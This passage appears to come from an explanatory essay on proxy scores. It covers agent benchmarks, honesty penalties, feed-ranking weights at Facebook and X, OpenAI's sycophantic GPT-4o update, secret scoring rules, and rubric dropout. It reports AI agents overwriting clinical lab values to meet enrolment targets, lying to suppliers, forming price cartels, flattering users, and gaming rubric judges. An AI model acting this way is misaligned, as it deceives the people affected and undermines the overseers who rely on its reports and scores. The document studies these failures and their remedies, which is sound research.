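Other studies give an already trained model a target and observe what it does, without training it on that target. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated workplaces with rules to follow and a performance target to meet, described in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. Another 25 had a laboratory result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10. MiniMax-M2.7 treated these results as probable data entry errors and overwrote them with lower numbers.

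Each workplace had two versions. In the "mandated" version, the prompt told the agent to achieve the result. In the "incentivized" version, it only explained why a good result mattered. A panel of four language models judged whether the agent had deliberately broken the rules, and no model judged its own runs. Twelve models took the test, including these four from leading American developers:

| Model | Violations, incentivized | Violations, mandated | Overall |
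|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 62.8% |

Models broke the rules even without a direct order, and two of them did so slightly more often than with one. Newer models weren't reliably safer than their predecessors. Violations rose in four product families and fell in five. Claude broke no rules, but 40 workplaces are too few to rule out failures in up to about 9% of such situations. Both versions of the test, with and without the order, included pressure to meet the target, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the models would have broken the rules without that pressure.

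*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets where sellers know more than their customers. GPT-5.1 agents were dishonest both when told to maximise their own economic position and by default, so a profit target may explain only part of the misconduct in such tests.

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, has tested newer models on *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is the final bank balance. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), the main problem was incompetence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once tried to close its business, then wrote complaints about fees charged after the supposed closure. Models now run the business well enough for their conduct to matter.

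Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports both. The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
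| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against other models |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing |

Opus 5.5 once lied to a new supplier, claiming that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. Yet it earned the least of the five models, while GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying. A high profit score therefore doesn't require dishonesty, at least in this simulation. The models were trained differently, so the table can't show whether lying raised or lowered any one model's profits.

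Andon Labs has since begun scoring models on profits from real businesses, in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. In the early figures, every business is losing money and none has made more than four sales, which is too little trade to tell whether profitable models behave worse.

### Putting honesty in the score

If deception spreads because honesty goes unrewarded, the obvious remedy is to reward honesty or penalise lying. Miceli-Barone and colleagues mention a 2022 bargaining system whose reward included a term to discourage falsehoods. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues trained a model on conversations, rewarding it for completing the task and penalising it for deception.

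Wei and colleagues tested a penalty in their courtroom and measured what it cost in persuasion. They listed 11 unacceptable methods, including invented evidence, threats and false promises, and subtracted 0.3 for each one that the auditor found:

$$r = (\mu_3 - \mu_0) + 0.1\,f - 0.3\,n$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\mu_3$ are the juror's probabilities of convicting before the first round and after the third, $f$ is the format score and $n$ is the number of unacceptable methods used. If we ignore the format score, a prosecutor who raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 with two such methods scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. An honest prosecutor who raises it only from 0.1 to 0.5 scores 0.4.

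After 200 training steps, the penalty cut the number of unacceptable methods per trial by 57% for Qwen3-4B and 55% for Qwen3-8B. The models still became more persuasive, but by only 27% and 26%. When persuasion alone was the score and the prompt was simpler, persuasiveness had increased by about 76% and 132% after 100 steps.

Results improved when Wei and colleagues first trained the models on honest arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini, then applied the same penalty. Use of unacceptable methods fell by 72% and 60%, and persuasion rose by 31% and 49%. Without the penalty, the benefit of these examples faded as training continued. The benefit of telling the model which methods were unacceptable also faded. The model sometimes noted in its written reasoning that a method was forbidden but used it anyway.

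The penalty reduced threats and other pressure more than it reduced falsehoods. It depended on how many methods the prosecutor used, not how often it used each one, so ten invented claims drew no larger a penalty than one. A method that raised the juror's probability by more than 0.3 was still worth using. Gating would remove that incentive by giving credit for persuasion only when the argument was honest, but Wei and colleagues didn't test it.

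Some of the improvement may also not be real, because the same language model played the juror and audited the arguments in both training and testing. The prosecutor could have learned methods that this auditor did not detect.

Wei and colleagues also trained the models to recognise invented evidence, without penalising them for using it. The models became almost perfect at spotting it, but used about as many unacceptable methods as before.

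## What happened in products that mixed engagement with other measures?

Facebook, Twitter and OpenAI have each put engagement into the combined score of a product with hundreds of millions of users. Real users can react in ways that a simulated audience doesn't, and people who write posts can adapt to the score. But these cases are harder to interpret than experiments, because the companies often changed several things at once and outsiders have had to rely on leaked documents, partial code releases and the companies' own accounts.

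Social media feeds are the clearest cases because their combined score is an explicit formula. For each post it might show, the system predicts how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities:

$$\text{score}(u, p) = \sum_a w_a \, P(\text{user } u \text{ takes action } a \text{ on post } p)$$

Staff choose the weights $w_a$, while a model learns the probabilities from past behaviour. The highest-scoring posts go near the top of the feed.

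### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that got friends and family talking to each other. Staff called the new score "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Its details came out in 2021, when The Wall Street Journal reported on leaked internal documents. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises a later Washington Post analysis based on documents and interviews with employees.

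According to the Journal, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for the relationship between the people involved. It wanted to encourage contact that people found meaningful, but the score counted interactions of any kind, so a long insult earned as many points as a long message of sympathy.

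Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the ranking change had pushed them to post more negative messages. The ranking system could only choose among existing posts, but the parties could see which posts spread and write more like them. The score therefore changed what people wrote as well as what they saw, much as a training score changes a model's responses.

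The score also made the problem harder to fix. Facebook's researchers proposed removing the extra credit for posts that the system expected people to reshare in long chains. The company did this for political and health content in 2020. According to an internal memo that the Journal described, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, didn't want to extend the change to other subjects if it would substantially reduce MSI, the score that the change was meant to correct.

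The angry emoji gives better evidence about the effect of a single weight. From 2017, Facebook counted every emoji reaction, including the angry one, as five likes. According to the Post, Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook lowered the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and that their activity on Facebook didn't fall.

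This comes closer than the other cases to a test of what one weight does. It also suggests that giving credit for angry reactions had been adding harm without adding the engagement that might have justified it. But Facebook made the measurements itself, and outsiders couldn't repeat them. The result also doesn't show that credit for every other kind of engagement could be removed with so little effect. Comments were worth far more points, so removing credit for them might have had a larger effect on activity.

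### Are X's weights public?

Twitter, now called X, published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. The release included a file with the weights for ten predicted actions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that Twitter had already updated the file once, and that platforms change such weights often.

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that xAI, Musk's AI company, published code for a new system in January 2026. A model called Phoenix now predicts the user's actions. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), which documents a 15 May update, describes how to run the whole pipeline. That version showed how the system fitted together but left out the numerical weights.

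The weights in X's algorithm have been public since 13 August 2026, when X added a configuration file containing them, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Two walk-throughs of the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), give matching values, and the second cites the line that sets the weight for copying a link. However, Partridge (2026), in *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026*, updated in October, says that xAI hasn't published a table to match the one from 2023.

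| Predicted action | Weight, April 2023 | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 | Not listed |
| Copying the link to share it | Not listed | 20 |
| Opening the author's profile | 12, if the user then likes or replies to a post | 0 |
| Marking "not interested" | −74, for any negative feedback of this kind | −43.2 |
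| Muting the author | Included in the −74 | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | Included in the −74 | −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

In X's algorithm, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like in 2023 and 10 times as much in August 2026. The August values may not have lasted, because Musk announced two more changes to the algorithm on 20 October. *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, in Tom's Guide, describes them as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies.

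### What the weights mean

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula uses the chance that one particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes and reports the post has received. A report from one person therefore doesn't subtract a fixed number of points from the post for everyone else. After the August release, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

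Reports are also far rarer than likes, and according to a comment in the code, the weights account for how often each action occurs. As with the university rankings, a criterion's weight alone doesn't show its influence. A probability that rarely exceeds one in a thousand can affect the ranking only if its weight is large.

The formula can favour a provocative post. In an invented example, post A is a pleasant photograph and post B is an inflammatory opinion. The viewer is less likely to like B, but more likely to reply to it or report it.

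| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of a report | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.148 | 0.351 |
| Score with the 2026 weights | 0.077 | 0.123 |

B ranks above A under both sets of weights because of its replies, which might all be angry. If the viewer's chance of reporting B were 0.05%, the penalty for reports would lower B's score under the 2026 weights to 0.053, below A's. The order of the two posts therefore depends on whether the model can distinguish a 0.02% chance from a 0.05% chance, which nobody can determine by reading the weights.

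X also applies other measures after adding up the predictions. To keep one prolific author from filling a user's feed, the system multiplies the score of that author's second post by 0.625 and the third by 0.4375, down to a minimum of 0.25. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It can also raise one post from a small account towards fifteenth or sixteenth place, and a final step replaces some high-scoring posts that are too similar to others.

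These adjustments multiply the score, so they reduce it by the same proportion however engaging the post is. If variety were instead rewarded with a bonus added to the sum, enough predicted replies could outweigh it. But the adjustments don't address hostility. An original post from someone the user follows keeps its full score if it is that author's first in the batch, even if it mainly provokes arguments.

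Some adjustments increase the importance of engagement. When two users follow each other, X raises the weight on replies to each other's original posts from 5 to 20. If the model predicts a 10% chance of a reply, the increase adds 1.5 to the post's score, three times what a like would add if it were certain to happen. The change helps friends' posts that are likely to start a conversation, but does little for those the user would read with interest and not answer.

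### What the code leaves out

The published formula uses predictions from Phoenix, but X hasn't released the trained parameters of the version that makes them. *What's missing*, a guide to the gaps in the August release, also lists the advertising auction, the method for building each user's history, and the prompts for the AI system that labels posts. X blanked out several cut-offs for when a problem is serious enough to act on. The August and September releases added code for training a small model on synthetic data, but a model trained on invented users won't reproduce X's predictions about real ones.

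Twitter's 2023 code release had similar gaps. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called it a heavily redacted and incomplete part of the ranking system, although he saw no sign that the published code was inauthentic. Without the trained models and the data, readers could see how the system weighted replies but not which posts it predicted people would reply to.

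Those predictions can also carry political bias. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that earlier code openly showed a preference for Musk's posts, whereas any such preference would now be built into the trained model. If insults and outrage have attracted many replies, the model will predict more replies to similar posts, and the formula will favour them even though it contains no term for insults or politics.

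Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that outsiders can't check whether X runs the code it publishes. X now lets users who post regularly download a file showing any labels its systems have applied to their accounts or posts. The file may help someone discover a restriction, but it doesn't prove that the live ranking uses the published weights.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

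Researchers can study a feed's effects without knowing its formula by comparing it with another way of choosing posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with Twitter in February 2023, shortly before the company released its code (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They recruited 806 users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The users then answered questions about the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each had come from.

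Participants said what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the tweet was hostile to one side and how it affected their view of each side. They judged that 62% of the political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and that 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38%. The ranked tweets also left readers with a worse opinion of their political opponents.

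Users slightly preferred Twitter's ranked selection overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones. The political tweets that attracted engagement therefore weren't the ones people said they wanted. People may reply to a post that infuriates them and still wish the feed had left it out.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed by ranking the tweets they had collected according to users' stated preferences. It contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility towards opponents. But users were less keen on tweets from the other political side, so the feed risked strengthening echo chambers. A platform that switched from engagement to stated preferences would still have to decide how much to value exposure to opposing views, and whether a user's dislike of such posts should settle the matter.

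The third feed only rearranged tweets that Twitter had already found. If the change were permanent, authors would adapt to the new ranking, as the European parties did to Facebook's. The exercise also could not show whether people would use Twitter less, which a company would want to know before making the change. Twitter would need to predict preferences for millions of posts from a limited number of survey answers, and those predictions would be another proxy.

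The audit compared two whole feeds. The ranked feed could include tweets from strangers, while the chronological one came only from accounts that the user followed. Some of the extra anger may therefore have come from the choice of candidate tweets, before Twitter applied any weights. The study shows that the system as a whole amplified hostile political content, but it can't be used to work out how much of this a lower weight on replies would have prevented.

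The same difficulty affects the results for individual accounts. Musk's tweets appeared 1,236 more times in the ranked selections than in the chronological ones, while those of the next most amplified account appeared 144 more times. Reuters appeared 518 fewer times and *The New York Times* 394 fewer. News organisations post often, so they take up many places in a chronological feed, and almost any ranking would reduce their share. Musk's lead is too large for that explanation alone, but the counts can't show whether it came from high predicted engagement or from a separate adjustment in his favour.

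Nature Asia (2026) describes a more recent experiment by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues with nearly 5,000 X users. Turning on the "For You" algorithm made users' political opinions more conservative, and the change persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. The algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and activists, and ranked traditional news outlets lower, as in the 2023 audit.

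This is stronger evidence that ranking can affect people, although it again tests a whole system rather than its weights. It also shows that replacing a score may not undo its effects. For example, the accounts people choose to follow while using one feed will still shape what they see in the next.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

A chatbot differs from a feed because training on user feedback changes what the system writes. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI says that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

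OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and an answer that pleased someone immediately could be bad for them later. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it published a second post that explained in more detail how the GPT‑4o update had gone wrong.

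The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal probably encouraged the sycophancy that the main one had been limiting.

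Two changes that each look harmless can together make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and the flattering one scores 0.6, so the honest answer leads by 0.2. On users' clicks, the honest answer scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. Adding clicks with a weight of 0.3 cuts the honest answer's lead by 0.12, to 0.08. A second change that favours flattery by 0.10 would, on its own, also leave the honest answer ahead. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.02.

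These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real weights. Testing each change alone would have shown the honest answer scoring higher every time, and only testing the changes together would have shown the reversal. With a method such as GRPO, even a lead of 0.02 could produce a strong push towards flattery.

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, and none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results, despite the testers' doubts.

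The user test was not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The new reward signal had just trained the model to attract thumbs-up, so a model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well. OpenAI also examines usage patterns and side-by-side preferences, which could share the same bias if people enjoy flattery. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but the training hadn't optimised for them.

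The case fits the experiments with simulated users, in which models learned to please people even when this harmed them, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and didn't report a test that removed only the new signal. It said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The clicks may have been the main cause or one of several, and outsiders can't calculate their share without the weights or a comparison between versions of the model.

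OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, then restored an earlier version of the model. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests looked good. Under that policy, testers' judgement can override good user results, much as a main criterion can override other scores under gating.

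OpenAI later scored responses for sycophancy and used the result as a reward signal in training GPT-5, according to the model's August 2025 system card. In the company's early measurements of real conversations, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying users than the most recent GPT-4o. OpenAI again did not publish the weights given to the different reward signals.

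When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users asked for the older model back. The company restored it for paying subscribers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. These users may have valued GPT-4o's warmth or style without wanting false praise. A thumbs-up looks the same whichever of these a user liked, so a developer who wants to keep the warmth and remove the flattery needs another measurement to tell them apart.

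User preferences also remained commercially important. In December 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on people's choices between pairs of responses in ChatGPT, a method staff called "local user preference optimization". People involved in the training said this had helped make the model popular. The Journal also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", seven months after the company had partly blamed such signals for a flawed update.

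## Does hiding the weights stop a system from gaming them?

Since August 2026, anyone who wants more reach on X has been able to look up how much a reply counts in its ranking algorithm. Secret weights would make this harder. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham made a similar case for secrecy in 1830, when he argued that candidates for the civil service shouldn't know which parts of their subject an examination would cover. They would then have to study everything, making "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part".

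Ederer and colleagues quote Bentham and cite more recent cases. *U.S. News* published the weights in its American law school ranking, including 25% for selectivity and 20% for graduate employment. Some schools took fewer full-time students to raise their median test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates. After English hospitals gamed a published list of targets, Bevan and Hood proposed in 2004 that the health service make its assessments more random.

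Secrecy works only if people respond to uncertainty by spreading their effort. An exam candidate who doesn't know the questions could still gamble on one topic. Ederer and colleagues worked out when an employee would spread their effort instead.

### A coin toss between two payment rules

In their model, an employee has two tasks, one of which takes less effort. The employee knows which one, but the employer thinks each task is equally likely to be the easier one. The employer wants a balance, because good work on one task is worth much less if the employee neglects the other.

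Let $e_1$ be the effort on the easier task and $e_2$ the effort on the harder one. Effort costs the employee $\tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + \lambda e_2)^2$, where $\lambda$ is above 1. If the employer announces equal pay for both tasks, the employee does only the easier one, however small the difference in difficulty. Paying more for the harder task would help, but the employer doesn't know which task that is. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't solve the problem either, because an employee who finds the first task easier will choose the contract that pays more for it, then ignore the second.

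The employer can instead toss a coin. On heads, the first task pays $\beta$ per unit of measured performance and the second pays $k\beta$, where $k$ is less than 1. On tails, the rates swap. The employee knows both rules and the odds, but has to do the work before learning how the coin landed.

A risk-averse person would rather have a certain £50 than an even chance of £100 or nothing. If such an employee worked on only one task, their pay would depend heavily on the coin. Equal effort would earn the same on heads as on tails, so it acts as insurance. When the employee puts some effort into both tasks, the amounts satisfy

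$$e_1 + \lambda e_2 = \frac{\beta(1+k)}{1+\lambda}, \qquad e_1 - e_2 = \frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)}\,\ln\frac{\lambda - k}{1 - k\lambda}$$

where $r$ measures risk aversion. Suppose the harder task costs 20% more effort ($\lambda = 1.2$), and the coin picks one task to pay at a rate of 1 while the other pays nothing ($\beta = 1$, $k = 0$).

| Risk aversion $r$ | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
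|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

When $r$ is below about 0.4, the employee ignores the harder task, just as they would if the employer announced equal rates.

The insurance motive costs the employer money, because a risk-averse employee will demand higher pay to accept a gamble. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published rule is better for the employer if the employer knows which task is easier, if the tasks are equally hard, or if the employee isn't risk-averse enough to work on both. It is also better if the employer cares too little about balance.

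Hiding the weights can work better for the employer than revealing them when the employer values balance highly and the employee only slightly prefers one task to the other. It can also work better when the employee is very risk-averse, or when errors in measuring the two tasks are small or tend to move together. In the most favourable cases, the employer does almost as well as if it knew which task was easier.

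These results compare only rules that are linear once the coin has landed. Ederer and colleagues note that if the employer could use any formula, it could publish one that gave the employee the same incentives as the coin toss and cost less, by paying them what the gamble was worth to them instead of making them take it. The coin toss is useful because such a formula would be hard to design and hard for employees to understand.

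### Random weights and a trained model

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average score, so a trained model resembles the employee with $r = 0$. If the weights of a weighted sum vary at random, whatever the response, the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k w_k s_k\Big] = \sum_k \mathbb{E}[w_k]\, s_k$$

A response's average score is the score it would get if every weight were fixed at its average. Hiding the weights therefore creates no new incentive for a policy that maximises the average score to balance the criteria.

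In the earlier example, answer A is accurate but impossible to follow, B is clear but wrong, and C is moderately good on both. Here, a coin toss decides whether only accuracy or only clarity counts. The last column uses the square root of the score as a simple model of how much a risk-averse person would value it.

| Answer | Score if accuracy counts | Score if clarity counts | Average score | Average square root |
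|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.63 |

The risk-averse person would choose C, but a policy trained on the average score would still avoid it.

This is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental finding. Hiding the coin does have an effect. If each prompt revealed which criterion counted, the policy could learn to write A when accuracy counted and B when clarity counted, and score 1 every time. Hiding the result prevents this and lowers the policy's average score to 0.5, but it doesn't make the balanced answer the highest-scoring one.

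Hiding the scoring weights offers even less protection when they are fixed. Like the format weight in R1-Zero's training, fixed weights affect every update whether or not the developer discloses them. Telling a model the scoring weights could still matter if it forms beliefs about its grader and acts on those beliefs.

The argument about averages can fail in several ways, most simply when the score is non-linear. If the developer took the square root of the total after each toss, training would favour C, as in the last column of the table. But the developer could also drop the coin and score each answer by its weaker quality, as described earlier. Ederer and colleagues' remark about complicated payment formulas applies here too, and a computer can easily follow a complicated formula.

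The weights could also depend on the response. In an earlier version of their paper, Ederer and colleagues considered an employer who chooses between the two payment rules after seeing the results. An employer who wants to pay less will apply the higher rate to the weaker result. The employee then balances effort more evenly than if a coin toss decided the rule, and bears less risk. But choosing the rule this way amounts to using a non-linear score that gives extra weight to the weaker criterion.

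GRPO is another exception because it divides by the spread of the scores after applying the weights. If a coin toss leaves only one criterion in the score, GRPO standardises that criterion by itself. Over many tosses, the average advantage is half of MO-GRPO's, so the coin toss can also favour short wrong answers when they are rarer than correct ones. In the earlier group with four correct but long responses and one short wrong one, fixed equal weights gave these five the same advantage. With the coin toss, each correct response gets an average advantage of +0.31 and the short wrong one gets +0.82.

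### When people have to guess the rule

Secrecy matters more when the people or companies being scored base their behaviour on what they believe about the rule. People who write posts do this, and so do developers who tune a model for a benchmark with private test questions. The field of strategic classification studies such cases, usually with the example of a bank deciding who gets a loan. Applicants can spend effort or money to look more creditworthy, for instance by opening extra credit cards, without becoming more likely to repay.

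Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens when applicants have to infer the bank's rule from other people's results. The bank has already adjusted its rule to allow for gaming, on the assumption that applicants know it. Let $f$ be the real rule and $\hat{f}$ the applicants' guess. The price of opacity is the increase in the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their guess instead of the real rule:

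$$\text{price of opacity} = \text{err}(f, \hat{f}) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

A small error in the guess can affect many people. Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose true credit score is at least 600. Applicants can add up to 50 points by gaming, so the bank sets the bar at 650. If the bar is public, everyone with a true score of at least 600 can reach it and nobody else can.

If applicants think the bar is 640, those with true scores between 600 and 640 raise them to 640 and stop, while those between 640 and 650 think they have already passed. The bank turns them all away, so underestimating the bar by 10 points excludes everyone in a 50-point range. If applicants think the bar is 660, only those between 600 and 610 lose out, because they believe they can't reach it.

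Ghalme and colleagues proved that secrecy raises the bank's error rate whenever it changes the outcome for a share of applicants more than twice the bank's error rate under a public rule. If the bank gets 5% of decisions wrong when its rule is public, secrecy can correct at most those 5%. If secrecy changes the outcome for more than 10% of applicants, it must create more errors than it corrects. Below that threshold, secrecy can raise or lower the error rate, since applicants' mistakes sometimes cancel out the bank's.

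They then simulated gaming with 20,222 loan applications from the lending website Prosper. When applicants had seen only a few other people's results, secrecy raised the bank's error rate by about 9 percentage points. Even when each applicant had seen 4,096 results, the increase was about 4 points. Applicants with few contacts had less to learn from, so secrecy especially disadvantaged them.

The harm arises because the bank can't predict how applicants will respond. Ghalme and colleagues show that a bank that knew applicants' guesses about its rule could take them into account when choosing the rule. Hiding the rule makes those guesses harder to know.

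Randomness can help the bank, but the benefit may depend on when applicants learn the result. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, studied a bank that draws a rule at random for each new applicant. They measured the bank's regret, which is how many more mistakes it makes than the best single rule would have. If applicants know the odds but respond before the draw, as Ederer's employee does, regret can grow in proportion to the number of applicants, whatever method the bank uses. If applicants see the chosen rule before they respond, the bank can keep regret growing more slowly than the number of applicants, so the extra mistakes per applicant shrink towards zero.

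Hiding the rule creates another difficulty when decisions are repeated. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) assumes that applicants know the past rules but not the current one. The applicants respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each rule counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one after it. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a university that has long rewarded one kind of preparation switches to another, applicants will give the new kind more weight than the old only after the university has used the new rule seven times. Until then, the university may keep rejecting good candidates who prepared for the old rule.

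Shao and colleagues proved that hiding the rule can multiply the number of mistakes by about $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 in this example. It can also multiply mistakes by the number of starting profiles that applicants can disguise as the same one. These are worst cases for a decision-maker that doesn't randomise, so they don't predict the damage in an ordinary admissions system.

Partial secrecy can do better than full disclosure. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an unqualified applicant gains 1 from being accepted but loses 0.75 by imitating a qualified one. If the applicant knows the imitation will work, they gain 0.25 overall. If they think it has only an even chance, they expect to lose 0.25, so they don't try. This deters even someone who isn't risk-averse, because the loss of 0.75 is certain and the reward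 isn't. The decision-maker can also reveal just enough to help the people it wants to accept, as when a technology company tells candidates that an interview will cover lists and binary trees.

Training a model usually involves no comparable penalty for trying a shortcut, apart from any penalty for moving too far from the original model. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, says that researchers have no standard model of what people know about partly hidden rules. The theory shows that secrecy can backfire, but it doesn't give developers a general rule to apply to a particular score.

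### A rubric that changes at every step

The nearest experiment with AI training changes the weights at random. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, usually of around 30 weighted criteria. At every training step, the method removes a random share of the criteria, keeps at least three, and calculates the score from the rest:

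$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ is kept and 0 if it is removed. All 16 responses to a question are scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can compare them fairly. The next step uses a new selection. Removing a criterion sets its weight to zero for that step, so the experiment tests random weights more than secrecy.

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training because it was cheap enough to score every response. To tell whether the models were improving or only learning what that judge rewarded, they tested the models every 20 steps on questions from outside the training data and had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. Claude is a stronger model from a different company and cost at least 20 times as much to use.

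The medical test used HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 questions with rubrics written by doctors. In the ordinary run of an 8-billion-parameter model without dropout, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak.

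The stronger judge's scores fell while the other judge's rose. Greater strictness alone wouldn't explain this, because it would have lowered the stronger judge's scores throughout. The scores alone can't rule out a particular bias against the style the model was learning. But Yang and colleagues also looked at the responses. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content. On the science questions, every late response reached the length limit.

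Yang and colleagues credit Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) with measuring the same rise and fall with reward models. As training continues to raise a reward model's score, the true score rises, peaks and then declines. The rubric runs follow this pattern even though their criteria are written in plain language, so a developer who can read every criterion can still end up with a model that games them.

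Dropout reduced the decline. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model in percent. The highest score and the late average (steps 400 to 600) come from the stronger judge.

| Questions | Criteria dropped | Highest score | Late average | Criteria only the training judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 |
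| Medical | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

The largest late gain was 7 points, on the science questions. The score there still fell 16.4 points from its peak to step 600, about three-quarters as much as without dropout. When Yang and colleagues extended the 50% dropout runs to two passes through the data, the advantage over ordinary training remained. Dropping too many criteria removed the advantage. With about 60% dropped, the medical score was half a point lower than without dropout.

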